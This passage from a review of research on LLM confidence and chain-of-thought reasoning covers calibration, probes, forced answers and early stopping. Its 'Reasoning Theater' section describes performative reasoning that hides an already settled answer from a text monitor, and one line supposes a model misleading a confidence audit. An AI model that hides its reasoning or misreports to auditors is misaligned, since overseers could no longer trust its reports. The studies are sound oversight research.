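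The MathVista result is less clear. Masking the answer recovered only about a fifth of the loss, and the correlation between answer probability and correctness, another measure of ranking, rose only from 0.04 to 0.06, compared with 0.31 for direct answers. Random masking made the ranking worse than chance. Welch and colleagues suggest that masking may destroy parts of the calculation. If the answer is 6, masking every "6" could also remove numbers from earlier steps. The gap between answer masking and random masking is similar on both datasets (0.27 on OK-VQA and 0.23 on MathVista). This would suggest that naming the answer has a similar effect on both, but only if random masking does as much unrelated damage as answer masking, which is uncertain.

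The researchers also had the model reason and answer repeatedly in one conversation, on 200 MathVista questions, with all its earlier reasoning and answers in context. After one round, the log probability of its answers rose almost to zero, a probability of nearly 1. They state that the model was becoming more likely to repeat itself, not more accurate.

### The same problem in a preregistered study

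*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from text-only questions. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their planned analyses in advance. In one of these, they planned to compare each model's token probabilities with its stated confidence and check both against the right answers. Their prompts asked for brief reasoning before the answer, limited to 100 words on several question sets.

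The researchers then noticed that their prompts conflicted with this plan. They write that if the reasoning contains a phrase such as "therefore the answer should be: C", the probabilities at the final answer are "significantly biased". They still reported the planned comparison for GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence and had similar or slightly worse expected calibration error (ECE).

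This is only observational support for Welch and colleagues' explanation, because Michael and colleagues did not compare the same questions with and without reasoning or remove the named answer from the text. The similar ECEs also don't show that the token probabilities were sound, because the models stated their confidence after the same reasoning. On a set of law-school logic questions, the three models stated an average confidence of 86% to 90% but were right only 34% to 38% of the time.

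### Does the reasoning supply real evidence?

A reasoning trace can contain correct calculations, relevant facts and good reasons to reject an option, so higher confidence after reasoning may be justified. Even a model that weighs good evidence properly will sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 reasoned answers a probability of 0.99. About ten will be wrong, and its confidence in those ten will probably have risen too. To judge whether the higher confidence is justified, we need to know how many of the confident answers are wrong and whether the scores still rank right answers above wrong ones.

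Several of the results above fit both explanations. Welch and colleagues tracked the probability of the final answer through each MathVista trace and found that it rose at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers. But they chose which answer to track based on where the trace ended, and the probability of that answer will usually rise along the way whether the reasoning is good or bad.

The results in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) are similarly ambiguous. The study cut traces at several points, sampled eight continuations from each, and measured the entropy of the resulting answers. Entropy fell along the trace and ended low whether the final answer was right or wrong. The models settled on an answer as they reasoned, but the fall in entropy doesn't show whether strong evidence led them to it.

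The loss of ranking quality is harder to explain by real evidence, though how much harder depends on the dataset. On MathVista, reasoning may have mainly corrected answers the model was unsure of, which would make the remaining errors harder to detect even if the probabilities properly reflected the evidence. That can't explain the pet results, where Qwen3-VL 8B became slightly less accurate with prompted reasoning and its ratio still fell from 0.710 to 0.231. The OK-VQA masking test also counts against an explanation based only on evidence, because hiding genuine evidence should not improve the ranking.

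Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) show in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* that having an answer in the text can raise a model's confidence without any reasoning. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and recorded the probabilities of the two options. They then asked again, with the model's first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". In some conditions, they also gave it advice that supposedly came from another model. In the neutral condition, the advice was blank, so the model learned nothing new about the city.

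Neutral advice should not have changed the model's confidence in its first choice. That confidence was 0.210 too high on average when the model's earlier answer was visible to it, and 0.001 too high when the answer was hidden. With neutral advice and its earlier answer visible, the model never changed its answer. GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep an answer when it was visible to them.

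Simple copying doesn't fully explain the higher confidence in wrong answers. In a control task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the swapped answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real first answer. However, the task was so easy that the model could recognize the wrong answer immediately. It might copy more when it is unsure, which is when its confidence matters most.

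He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for commitment in the reasoning process itself. If a reasoner updates its beliefs rationally, its current belief should not predict the direction of the next change:

expected change in belief, given the current belief = 0

A reasoner's current belief should not predict how that belief will change, because the reasoner could have made any predictable change already. One study tested this in six models on forecasting questions, debates about values, and decisions on whether to accept academic papers. It fitted a line relating the change in belief at each step to the belief before it, and used the slope as a score. A positive slope means that the more a model favors a claim, the more its belief in that claim tends to rise.

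The slope was positive in 51 of 54 chain-of-thought setups. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for the debates. With a slope of 0.1, a model that starts at 0.9 is expected to move 0.04 further upward at each step than one that starts at 0.5. These biases are small at each step but could accumulate over a long trace.

A second model rated the beliefs from the text, so the study doesn't measure answer-token probabilities. Independent errors in that model's ratings of the starting beliefs would push the slope downward, so they are unlikely to explain the positive values. Excessive caution at the start might explain them, because a model that begins too close to 0.5 should move further in the direction it already leans. But on forecasting questions, setups with larger slopes, positive or negative, tended to make worse predictions, which suggests that the drift was usually harmful.

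Other studies show that reasoning can provide useful information about correctness. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. It also became more accurate as the trace progressed, which did not happen in the non-reasoning models. The researchers attribute this to habits such as exploring alternatives and backtracking, and found that prompting non-reasoning models to do the same improved their calibration too. A model can base a lower stated confidence on the doubts and failed attempts recorded in its trace, even if the answer token's probability is close to 1.

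The answer tokens can also remain informative. *Know What You Know* (2026) tested two small models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Entropy in the answer segment, which follows the reasoning, was lower for right answers than for wrong ones, and it separated them better than entropy in the reasoning did. Differences in answer length did not explain this. The result is compatible with the low final entropy in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, because eight samples usually cannot distinguish a probability of 0.99 from one of 0.9999. An answer segment may also include several sentences of explanation, so its entropy can contain more information than the entropy of the first answer token.

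In vision-language models, entropy in the answer segment was a much less reliable sign of error. Raghu and Pandev (2026), in *Don't Blink*, tested three reasoning models on three datasets. Wrong answers had significantly higher entropy in the answer segment in only one of the nine model-dataset combinations. When they averaged entropy over the whole response, including the reasoning, it was significantly higher for wrong answers in all nine.

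Raghu and Pandev also measured the models' attention to the parts of the image needed to answer the question. This attention fell by 53% to 91% between the start of the reasoning and the end of the answer, depending on the model and dataset. The drop fits the idea that the answer comes to depend more on the model's own text and less on the image. But a longer trace gives the model more text to divide its attention among, so some decline would be expected even if the model continued to use the image properly.

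## Does the model already have an answer before it reasons?

Models often already have an answer before they reason on questions that mainly require recall. If researchers make a model answer before it writes any reasoning, it frequently gives the same answer it would have given afterward. On questions that need calculation or search, the answer more often forms during the reasoning. An early answer can be wrong, and reasoning often doesn't correct it.

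### Stopping a model early

Lanham and colleagues used forced answering to look for post-hoc reasoning, reasoning that a model writes after its conclusion is settled. If cutting a trace short leaves the answer unchanged, the missing sentences probably didn't determine it. They tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks and sampled 100 traces per question. The traces averaged four sentences.

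The table shows five of the tasks. The last column is roughly the share of early answers that differed from the final one, averaged over all the points where the researchers cut the trace.

| | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Early answers that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| MMLU | 68% | 71% | 0.12 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 |
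| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy and two other sets of science questions.

On ARC Easy, accuracy alone nearly guarantees that a model's answers with and without reasoning will mostly agree. If a model is right 96% of the time both ways, it must be right both times on at least 92% of the questions, so its answers can differ on at most 8%. Two right answers always match, even if the model worked out the second one from scratch. High agreement on an easy test is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning was unnecessary.

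More surprisingly, reasoning changed many answers on LogiQA but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, so it must have made almost as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Probe*, ran a similar test on open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Before the reasoning and after each sentence of it, they added the words "So, the answer is (" and recorded the probability of each option letter. They counted a question as answered early only if the same letter had the highest probability every time. On MMLU, several models met this criterion on nearly half the questions.

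Answers that never changed were more accurate than answers that did, generally by more than 20 percentage points. The models tended to change their answers on harder questions, and they changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, so the gap doesn't mean that changing an answer does harm.

A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged at least one error in the reasoning behind about 21% of the right answers on a harder set of ARC questions. In one example, the model wrongly gave the relation between the earth and the moon as the cause, which matched option A, but then chose C, the correct answer. Its probability for C dropped sharply at the mistaken sentence and later recovered.

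### What forced answers, probes and readers measure

A forced answer may be a result of the interruption rather than one the model already had. Suppose a trace on the average-speed problem has reached "360 km in 5 hours" but hasn't yet divided the two numbers. The forced answer might still be b, because the model can do the division while processing the inserted text.

The inserted text can also change the answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists this as one limitation of its test, because asking for only the answer may change how the model processes the question. Boppana and colleagues found a clearer sign of the problem in two models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. In the second half of the reasoning, forced answers became less likely to match the final answer, even though the model had more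 reasoning to use. The researchers suggest that the forced answer may depend too heavily on whatever the model was working out at that point. For example, a model interrupted while checking option c might answer c.

A probe adds no text, so it can't interrupt or disturb the reasoning. It is a small classifier that predicts a model's final answer from its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes each token. To train the probe, researchers collect many complete traces, label each one with its final answer, and use the activations up to some point as input. However, the probe may detect information in the activations that the model wouldn't have used.

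Probes may also be harder for a model to mislead than direct questions about its confidence. *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues, 2025) studied how a model's view of the answer changes as it solves logic problems. According to a later forum post, *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, the researchers cut the reasoning short and asked the model how confident it was. The post notes that a model could recognize such a question as an audit and report a misleading figure.

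A third option is to give the partial trace to another language model, called a monitor, and ask which answer the trace points to. The monitor has only the written text. If a probe or a forced answer identifies the final answer long before the monitor does, the trace has omitted information about the answer that was already available from the model.

### Reasoning Theater

Boppana and colleagues compared all three methods on DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They used MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond, an especially hard subset of GPQA. To force an answer, they closed the reasoning section and wrote the start of the answer, so the model only had to fill in the letter. Their monitor was Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each method, they measured how often the prediction matched the model's final answer.

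On MMLU-Redux, probes and forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, while the monitor needed much more of the trace. The researchers call this performative reasoning, because the model keeps writing as though it were still working out an answer that they can already read from its activations. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started out less accurate and improved gradually, which suggests that the model was using the reasoning to reach its answer. But on about 60% of those questions, the probe, the forced answer or both matched R1's final choice at the start.

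To put a number on the difference, they measured how fast each method's accuracy rose along the trace, and took the gap between the monitor's rate and that of the other method:

| | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

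These figures are differences in slope, so 0.417 doesn't mean the probe was 42 percentage points more accurate than the monitor. Suppose a probe's accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.95 over a trace while the monitor's rises from 0.45 to 0.95. Over the whole trace, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.50, and the difference is 0.40. If the monitor instead stayed 30 points behind the probe throughout, the difference would be zero, even though the text would leave out just as much at the end as at the beginning.

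The contrast between easy and hard questions is very large for R1 but much smaller for GPT-OSS, whose figures on GPQA-Diamond are more than half those on MMLU-Redux. The monitor's instructions also account for some of the early gap, because they required it to give no answer unless the text clearly leaned towards one option, and to treat a neutral review of the options as no evidence.

Larger models tended to have their answers sooner. Averaged over all positions in the trace, the best probe predicted the final MMLU answer 55% of the time for a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, 73% for one with 32 billion, and 88% for the full R1. This fits the idea that early answers come mostly from recall, since larger models can recall more facts, while smaller ones may have to work them out.

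### Why simple probes failed

The 88% figure comes from an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token and combines the activations of the whole trace so far. A linear probe, which reads the activation at only one token, reached 32%, barely better than the 28% for an attention probe trained on random labels. The researchers' explanation is that the model doesn't keep its current answer available at every token, so a probe has to collect it from the places where it appears.

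*Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* found a similar result with linear probes. The author gave Gemma 3 27B 500 two-option questions from MMLU-Pro. The reasoning traces averaged 260 tokens, and the probes were trained to predict the correct option from single tokens among the last 100 of each trace. Their accuracy stayed close to chance until the last 40 tokens and matched the model's accuracy only in the last 10. An earlier project with smaller models had also found little sign of the answer until shortly before the models wrote it.

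The author concluded that the model mainly uses its reasoning as a scratchpad and computes the answer at the end. Boppana and colleagues' results suggest instead that the answer was present but spread over many tokens. The author recognized this possibility and proposed trying probes with attention next. The two experiments can't show which explanation is right because they used different models and questions. The forum probes also predicted the correct answer, whereas Boppana and colleagues' probes predicted the model's own answer.

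Linear probes are better at predicting whether the model will be right than at predicting its answer. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found this signal of correctness within the first few tokens of reasoning, even after balancing the difficulty of the problems. Simple probes may therefore be able to tell that a model will probably succeed before they can tell what its answer will be.

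### Is backtracking real?

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider". If these phrases were just as common when the answer was already settled, they would be mere habit. Boppana and colleagues had their monitor label each step in which a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. They then selected the traces in which the probe gave one answer a probability of at least 0.9 throughout. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, 215 of 522 traces qualified.

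These steady traces had 0.020 such steps per reasoning step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. Backtracking was about twice as common when the model's answer was less certain, which is evidence that it often reflects real uncertainty. But it was still too common in steady traces to support the abstract's claim that such steps occur almost exclusively in traces with large shifts in belief.

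The timing results don't show whether the model changes its answer before or after it writes about the change. The researchers looked for sudden changes in the probe's leading probability and checked whether backtracking occurred within ten steps of them. R1 backtracked about twice as often after such a change on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, the backtracking seemed to come before the change in probability. The results also varied with the size of the window and the threshold for a sudden change.

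### Forecasts that hardly change

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) found in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that a specialized model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, often had its forecast before it reasoned. The model answers open questions about future events, such as which stadium will host a particular football match. Most prompts in the main test set include several news articles. The researchers forced an answer by giving the model an empty reasoning section and opening the answer field. They collected ten forced and ten reasoned answers to each question.

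The forced answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67% of the questions in the main test set, and on 64% and 56% in two sets that differed more from the training data. The abstract's description of forecasts as largely fixed before reasoning begins is fair for the main test set, but on the third set 44% of the answers were different.

Some of the mismatches may also come from random sampling, which can produce different answers to the same question, rather than from reasoning. In a smaller model from the same family, the most common answer made up only 66% of ten reasoned samples at the lowest temperature tested, and 30% at the highest. To separate the effects of sampling and reasoning, we would need to know how often the most common answers from two sets of reasoned samples match.

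The average confidence that the model stated in words for each question was nearly the same with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test set. But reasoning raised the token probability of the model's leading answer on 67% of the questions, while accuracy rose by only 1.9 percentage points. Chat models show the same pattern on multiple-choice tests, where token probability becomes more concentrated on one answer than the improvement in accuracy justifies.

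The written reasoning also did not always reflect what the forecast depended on. In tests of an 8-billion-parameter version, the researchers removed one news article at a time. This changed the model's stated probability by more than 0.05 in 460 cases. In 107 of them (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs with the same prompt.

### Answers that form during the reasoning

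Other experiments found almost no sign of the answer at the start. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped a model after each step of its reasoning and asked for an answer. On problems the model eventually solved, it gave the right answer after the first step less than 5% of the time, and its accuracy improved gradually with each further step.

*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) studied problems with several valid solutions, where a model has to search for one. The researchers cut each reasoning trace at several points, let the model continue, and measured how often it reached the same solution as in the original trace. This share rose around the point where the model first tried that solution, by 44 percentage points for Qwen3 1.7B, 18 for OLMo and 11 for gpt-oss-20b. These figures are imprecise because there were only 23 or 24 traces per model, but they suggest that the search itself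 helped determine the answer.

A direct answer is most likely to match the reasoned one when the model can recall the answer or find it in the prompt, and least likely when the answer depends on intermediate results that the model has not yet written down. Model size also matters, because a large model may simply recall an answer that a small one has to work out in several steps.

### Entropy along the trace

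Another way to track the answer is to sample it repeatedly. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, Xinghao Zhao had Qwen2.5 7B write one trace for each of 300 GSM8K problems. After each step, Zhao sampled five continuations of up to 150 tokens and calculated the entropy of their final answers. The model could keep reasoning in these continuations because no inserted text prompted it to answer immediately. The samples therefore show which answers the trace was leading to, rather than what the model would have answered without further reasoning.

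Agreement among the five samples after the first step was almost useless for predicting whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.547. The pattern over the whole trace was more informative. Answers were more accurate when entropy never rose from one step to the next:

| | Entropy never rose | Entropy rose at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, 300 GSM8K problems | 68.8% | 46.8% |
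| Qwen2.5 7B, all 1,319 GSM8K problems | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-500 | 63.7% | 30.4% |
| Mistral 7B, 300 GSM8K problems | 72.3% | 37.6% |

The gap in the first row is probably too large. When Zhao repeated that experiment with three other random seeds, the gaps were 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2 percentage points, an average of 9.1. In the original run, the model also solved only 63% of the problems, compared with about 90% of the full set. That difference is far too large for a random sample of 300, so some other part of the setup must have differed. A gap of roughly 9 to 12 points is a better estimate for this model on GSM8K.

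The total fall in entropy, by contrast, did not predict correctness. Zhao takes this to mean that the shape of the path matters more than the size of the drop. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. If all five samples agree at every step, entropy stays at zero, so it never rises but also never falls. Easy problems probably produce many such traces. The rule would then select problems that were easy from the start, while a large fall would mark problems on which the samples disagreed at first.

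Trace length is another complication, because a longer trace has more steps at which entropy could rise, and harder problems tend to need more steps. Zhao compared several scores by the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all levels of coverage (lower is better). Preferring shorter traces scored 0.310, and the entropy rule scored 0.311. When the system answered 74% of the questions, the entropy rule did better, with 68.8% of its answers right, compared with 65.6% for trace length. It also remained a significant predictor after Zhao controlled for length. But agreement among three complete traces did slightly better at the same coverage, at 70.6%, and used fewer tokens.

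### Does calibration get worse at later steps?

Zhao's ECE for token-based confidence rises from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth, most likely because the two values come from different sets of problems. All 300 problems had a first step, but only 42 had an eighth (25 according to another table in the paper).

The way Zhao calculated confidence makes it possible to check this. For each step, the score was:

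confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + 1.5))

Here m is the average log probability of the tokens in the step. Since m can't be greater than zero, confidence can't exceed 0.818. At the first step, all 300 scores lay between 0.802 and 0.818, so they fell into a single bin, and ECE was the difference between average confidence and accuracy. Accuracy was 0.63, so ECE was about 0.82 − 0.63 = 0.19, which matches the reported figure.

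Average confidence barely changed between steps. If it was still about 0.82 at the eighth step, an ECE of 0.312 means that the model solved about half of the problems that reached that step. The increase in ECE would then come entirely from lower accuracy on problems with long traces. A fair test would follow the same 42 problems from the first step to the eighth.

### Early answers can be wrong

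Probes and forced answers can show that a model is unlikely to change its answer, but not that the answer is right. Suppose a model always solves the average-speed problem by taking the plain average of the two speeds. It would choose 70 km/h before reasoning, give the same answer wherever its reasoning was cut off, and finish with it. A probe that predicted this answer with a probability of 0.99 would be accurate about what the model will answer, even though 70 km/h is not the car's average speed.

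Sarfati and colleagues found many such cases. They measured the entropy of the forecasting model's eight most probable forced answers and divided the questions into thirds. In the lowest-entropy third, where the model had practically settled on one answer, it was right only 54% of the time without reasoning and 56% with it. In the highest-entropy third, accuracy rose from 9% to 13% with reasoning.

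When the forced answer to a forecasting question was wrong, reasoning rarely corrected it. The model's leading answer after reasoning was right 4% of the time, the same wrong answer 72% of the time, and a different wrong answer 24% of the time. The right answer was usually not among the candidates, so the model probably lacked information that more reasoning couldn't supply, such as a news report missing from both the prompt and the model's memory.

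Reasoning is more likely to correct an answer when the model has learned the relevant fact but hasn't used it yet. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, R1 had to give the output of a short piece of Python 3 code. The probe's top prediction was the Python 2 answer from the start, and its confidence in that answer rose to 90% as R1 reviewed the options. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the two versions. It then corrected its answer, and the probe's prediction changed too.

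## Can answer-token confidence decide whether and how long to reason?

Confidence in a direct answer can help a system decide when to skip reasoning, but the savings are modest and the best confidence score differs between models. Once a model has started reasoning, repeatedly forcing it to answer and measuring its confidence can show when the answer has settled. Stopping at that point typically saves 10% to 30% of the tokens and slightly lowers accuracy, though a settled answer can still be wrong.

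### Deciding whether to reason

A confidence gate works in three steps:

1. The model answers directly.
2. The system computes a confidence score for that answer.
3. If the score reaches a threshold, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise, the model answers again, this time with reasoning.

A low confidence score suggests that the direct answer is wrong, but reasoning is worth the extra tokens only if it is likely to produce a right one. For example, a model might have a 30% chance of answering one question correctly without reasoning and a 95% chance with it, while its chances on another question are 25% and 27%. A gate based only on confidence in the direct answer would prioritize the second question, where reasoning hardly helps. An ideal gate would estimate the gain, P(right with reasoning) − P(right without it), and weigh it against the number of extra tokens.

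Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, tested such gates on GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 8B. They used about 10,000 questions from seven datasets, which covered common sense, general knowledge, mathematics, science and logic. Their accuracy figures for GPT-OSS imply the following split:

| | Right with reasoning | Wrong with reasoning |
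|---|---|---|
| Direct answer right | 49.0% | 5.1% |
| Direct answer wrong | 30.9% | 15.0% |

For comparison, the study includes an "oracle", a hypothetical gate that uses reasoning exactly when the direct answer is wrong. It would reason on 45.9% of the questions and get 85.0% right, compared with 79.9% for a model that always reasons. But the model would still get about a third of those 45.9% wrong after reasoning. A gate that reasoned only when it would correct the direct answer would reach the same accuracy while reasoning on 30.9% of the questions. Even 85.0% is probably out of reach, because the oracle keeps every direct answer that is right by luck, and a confidence score can't be used to identify lucky guesses.

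### How much reasoning does a gate save?

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared four confidence scores:

- perplexity, which is e to the power of the average negative log probability of the answer's tokens (lower is more confident)
- the margin between the two most probable tokens
- P(True), for which the model judges its own answer in a second pass
- verbalized confidence

For a one-token answer, perplexity is 1 divided by the token's probability. In that case, both perplexity and the margin come from the same distribution as Gabriel and Wang's first-token score.

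To imitate real use, the researchers chose each threshold on a random 10% of the questions, applied it to the rest, and repeated this 100 times. They chose the threshold that required the least reasoning while keeping accuracy within one percentage point of the accuracy from reasoning on every question. The table shows the score that saved the most reasoning for each model. The "random gate" column gives the expected accuracy if the model reasoned on the same share of questions, chosen at random.

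| | Best score | Questions with reasoning | Accuracy, always reasoning | Accuracy, gated | Accuracy, random gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | Margin | 68% | 79.9% | 79.1% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | P(True) | 74% | 83.8% | 82.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | P(True) | 91% | 79.1% | 78.4% | 77.1% |

In the two larger models, the gate avoided reasoning on roughly a quarter to a third of the questions but achieved a smaller share of the possible token savings. GPT-OSS saved an average of 65 tokens per question, 13% of what it would have saved by never reasoning, and Qwen3 32B saved 171, or 19%. The share was smaller probably because the models would have reasoned only briefly on the questions they answer confidently.

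No confidence score worked well on every model. On GPT-OSS, margin and perplexity beat random selection at every level of reasoning use, while P(True) and verbalized confidence often did worse than random. On Qwen3 32B, P(True) was the most effective. That model's margin and perplexity values were so tightly bunched that the only threshold that preserved accuracy sent every question to reasoning. This bunching is a practical consequence of the polarization that Müller and colleagues described. On Qwen3 8B, no score beat random selection at every level.

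Savings also depended on the task. On MMLU and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, the larger models matched the accuracy of reasoning on every question with 30% to 50% fewer tokens. On GSM8K, little reasoning could be skipped because direct answers were usually wrong. For example, when asked to add up party guests from several families and subtract cancellations, a model answered 25 directly but got the correct answer, 14, after writing out the sums. On GPQA, more reasoning could be skipped, but the scores did a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones.

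The gates still triggered a lot of unnecessary reasoning. For Qwen3 32B, the gate sent 44% of all questions to reasoning even though the model had already answered them correctly.

Certainty-based Adaptive Reasoning, an earlier gate from *Prolonged Reasoning Is Not All You Need* (2025), decides whether to reason using only the perplexity of a short answer. It was more accurate than always giving short answers or always reasoning, in text-only and multimodal models. A gate can be more accurate than constant reasoning because reasoning sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one, as it did in 5.1% of cases in the GPT-OSS table.

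### Training the first token to choose

The first token of a reasoning trace normally reflects style, but training can make it control whether the model reasons at all. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains models to choose between two tokens right after the tag that opens the reasoning. A single line break starts a trace, and a double line break skips it. The reinforcement learning updates only this choice. It rewards each option by how many of eight attempts were right, with a small bonus for skipping. The reward depends on success both with and without reasoning, which is closer to the ideal target than confidence in a direct answer.

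The results for Qwen3 8B were mixed:

| | Problems with reasoning | Accuracy, always / never reasoning | Accuracy, trained gate | Accuracy, random gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 25% | 96.6% / 84.1% | 90.5% | 87.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 56% | 74.4% / 25.4% | 52.9% | 53.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 53% | 64.8% / 20.8% | 42.5% | 44.2% |

The last column is again an expected value, calculated from the original model's accuracy with and without reasoning. The trained model reasoned more often on the harder datasets, so it had learned something about difficulty. Within each AIME set, however, its choices were no better than random by this measure. The comparison isn't exact, because the fine-tuning may also have weakened the model's answers. Kim and colleagues found that the token's probability correlated only weakly with correctness, and they recommend treating the method as an adjustable control.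 Its main advantage is that it needed only about 2% of the training compute of an earlier method that trained on whole traces, although the earlier method was more accurate on the model they compared.

### Entropy After Think

A gate decides only once, before the reasoning starts. Early stopping lets the model begin and then checks repeatedly whether it can stop. Entropy After Think, which Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025) introduced in *EAT*, does this with a single answer token:

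1. The model writes a paragraph of reasoning.
2. The system temporarily adds the tag that ends the reasoning, followed by "Final answer:", and reads the entropy H of the next token.
3. It updates a running mean M and a running variance V:

   M ← (1 − α)M + αH

   V ← (1 − α)V + α(H − M)²

4. If V is below a threshold δ, the model stops and answers. Otherwise, the system removes the added text and the model writes another paragraph.

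Reasoning also stops if the model ends it on its own or reaches a token limit. After n readings, the algorithm divides V by 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ to correct for V starting at zero.

The researchers recommend an α of about 0.2, which gives most of the weight to roughly the last five readings, so the rule reacts with a delay. If V is 0.1 and the entropy then stays at the running mean, V takes 21 more readings to fall below 0.001.

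On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, the method used 12% to 22% fewer tokens than a fixed token limit that gave the same accuracy. The researchers generated one long trace per question and worked out afterwards where the rule would have stopped. Each reading takes about as much computation as generating one extra token. In tests with 8,000 tokens of context, a reading took less than 0.1 seconds, and generating a single full answer took more than 50 times as long. On MATH-500, the single-token entropy worked about as well as a confidence score computed over five answer tokens.

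A model other than the one reasoning can also measure answer-token confidence. A model with 1.5 billion parameters successfully stopped the reasoning of a Llama model with 70 billion, and a local Qwen model stopped that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose token probabilities were not available. The measuring model needs access to the full reasoning text.

The method did not help on the full GPQA-Diamond set. The savings reported for that benchmark cover only questions that the model eventually solved in more than 80% of attempts. On questions it couldn't solve, the entropy often never settled, so the model used its full reasoning allowance. A real system can't remove such questions in advance. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a second rule that stops reasoning when progress stalls.

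### Why one token can be enough

Next-token entropy inside a trace was much noisier, probably because much of it reflects uncertainty about wording. After the system adds the end tag and "Final answer:", the next token is usually part of the answer.

The first token is also part of the uncertainty of the whole answer:

entropy of the answer = entropy of the first token + expected entropy of the later tokens

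None of these terms can be negative, so the answer has at least as much entropy as its first token. But low entropy at the first token doesn't guarantee low entropy in the answer, because different answers can share a first token, as 70 and 72 do if the tokenizer treats each digit separately. Wang and colleagues say they can't explain why the first token tracks the rest of the answer so well. They expect it to be less informative for long outputs such as computer programs.

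The stopping rule also checks whether entropy is stable, regardless of its level. A lasting even split between two answers would satisfy it, as would steady confidence in a wrong answer, which keeps entropy close to zero. On some GPQA questions, accuracy fell as the reasoning continued, and entropy either never stabilized or stabilized only after the best stopping point.

### Waiting for repeated answers

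Dynasor decides when to stop reasoning by comparing the model's answers rather than their probabilities. It makes the model answer at regular intervals and stops the reasoning when several answers in a row agree, unless they contain hesitation words such as "wait". *Reasoning Without Self-Doubt* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported up to 29% fewer tokens on mathematics problems with no loss of accuracy. *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex* (2024) extends the approach to methods that sample or search over several reasoning paths.

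In a preregistered test, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, applied 3,520 versions of this kind of rule to saved traces from two models on three mathematics datasets. No version met any of the three standards set in advance, the strictest of which required saving at least 10% of tokens while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy. Dynasor's default settings saved 77% to 90% of the tokens on these traces but lowered accuracy by 56 to 70 points.

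A model can repeat an answer as a placeholder, only because the system demands one. In one trace, the model gave the wrong answer 37 ten times in a row before it reached the right answer, 46. Early answers also depend more on how the request is worded, which suggests that the model hasn't settled on them. When Mo and colleagues reworded the request at the same point in a trace, the answer changed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the trace, but only 16% of the time in the final third.

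Requiring more agreement helped, but it reduced the savings. A rule that required 12 matching answers saved 32% of the tokens, but 10.6% of its stops (216) locked in an answer that the model would have changed with more reasoning. Of these, 155 prevented a correction, 16 preserved a right answer that the model would have lost, and 45 kept one wrong answer instead of another.

DEER, a method that uses token probabilities, met all three standards. It waits for a natural break in the reasoning, forces a trial answer, and stops if the average probability of the answer's tokens is high enough. At the strictest standard, it saved 28.2% of the tokens and lost 0.33 points. To find out why it did better, Mo and colleagues varied the signal and the timing separately:

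| Signal | When the system checks | Largest saving with a loss of at most one point |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between answers | The study's own schedule | 0.2% |
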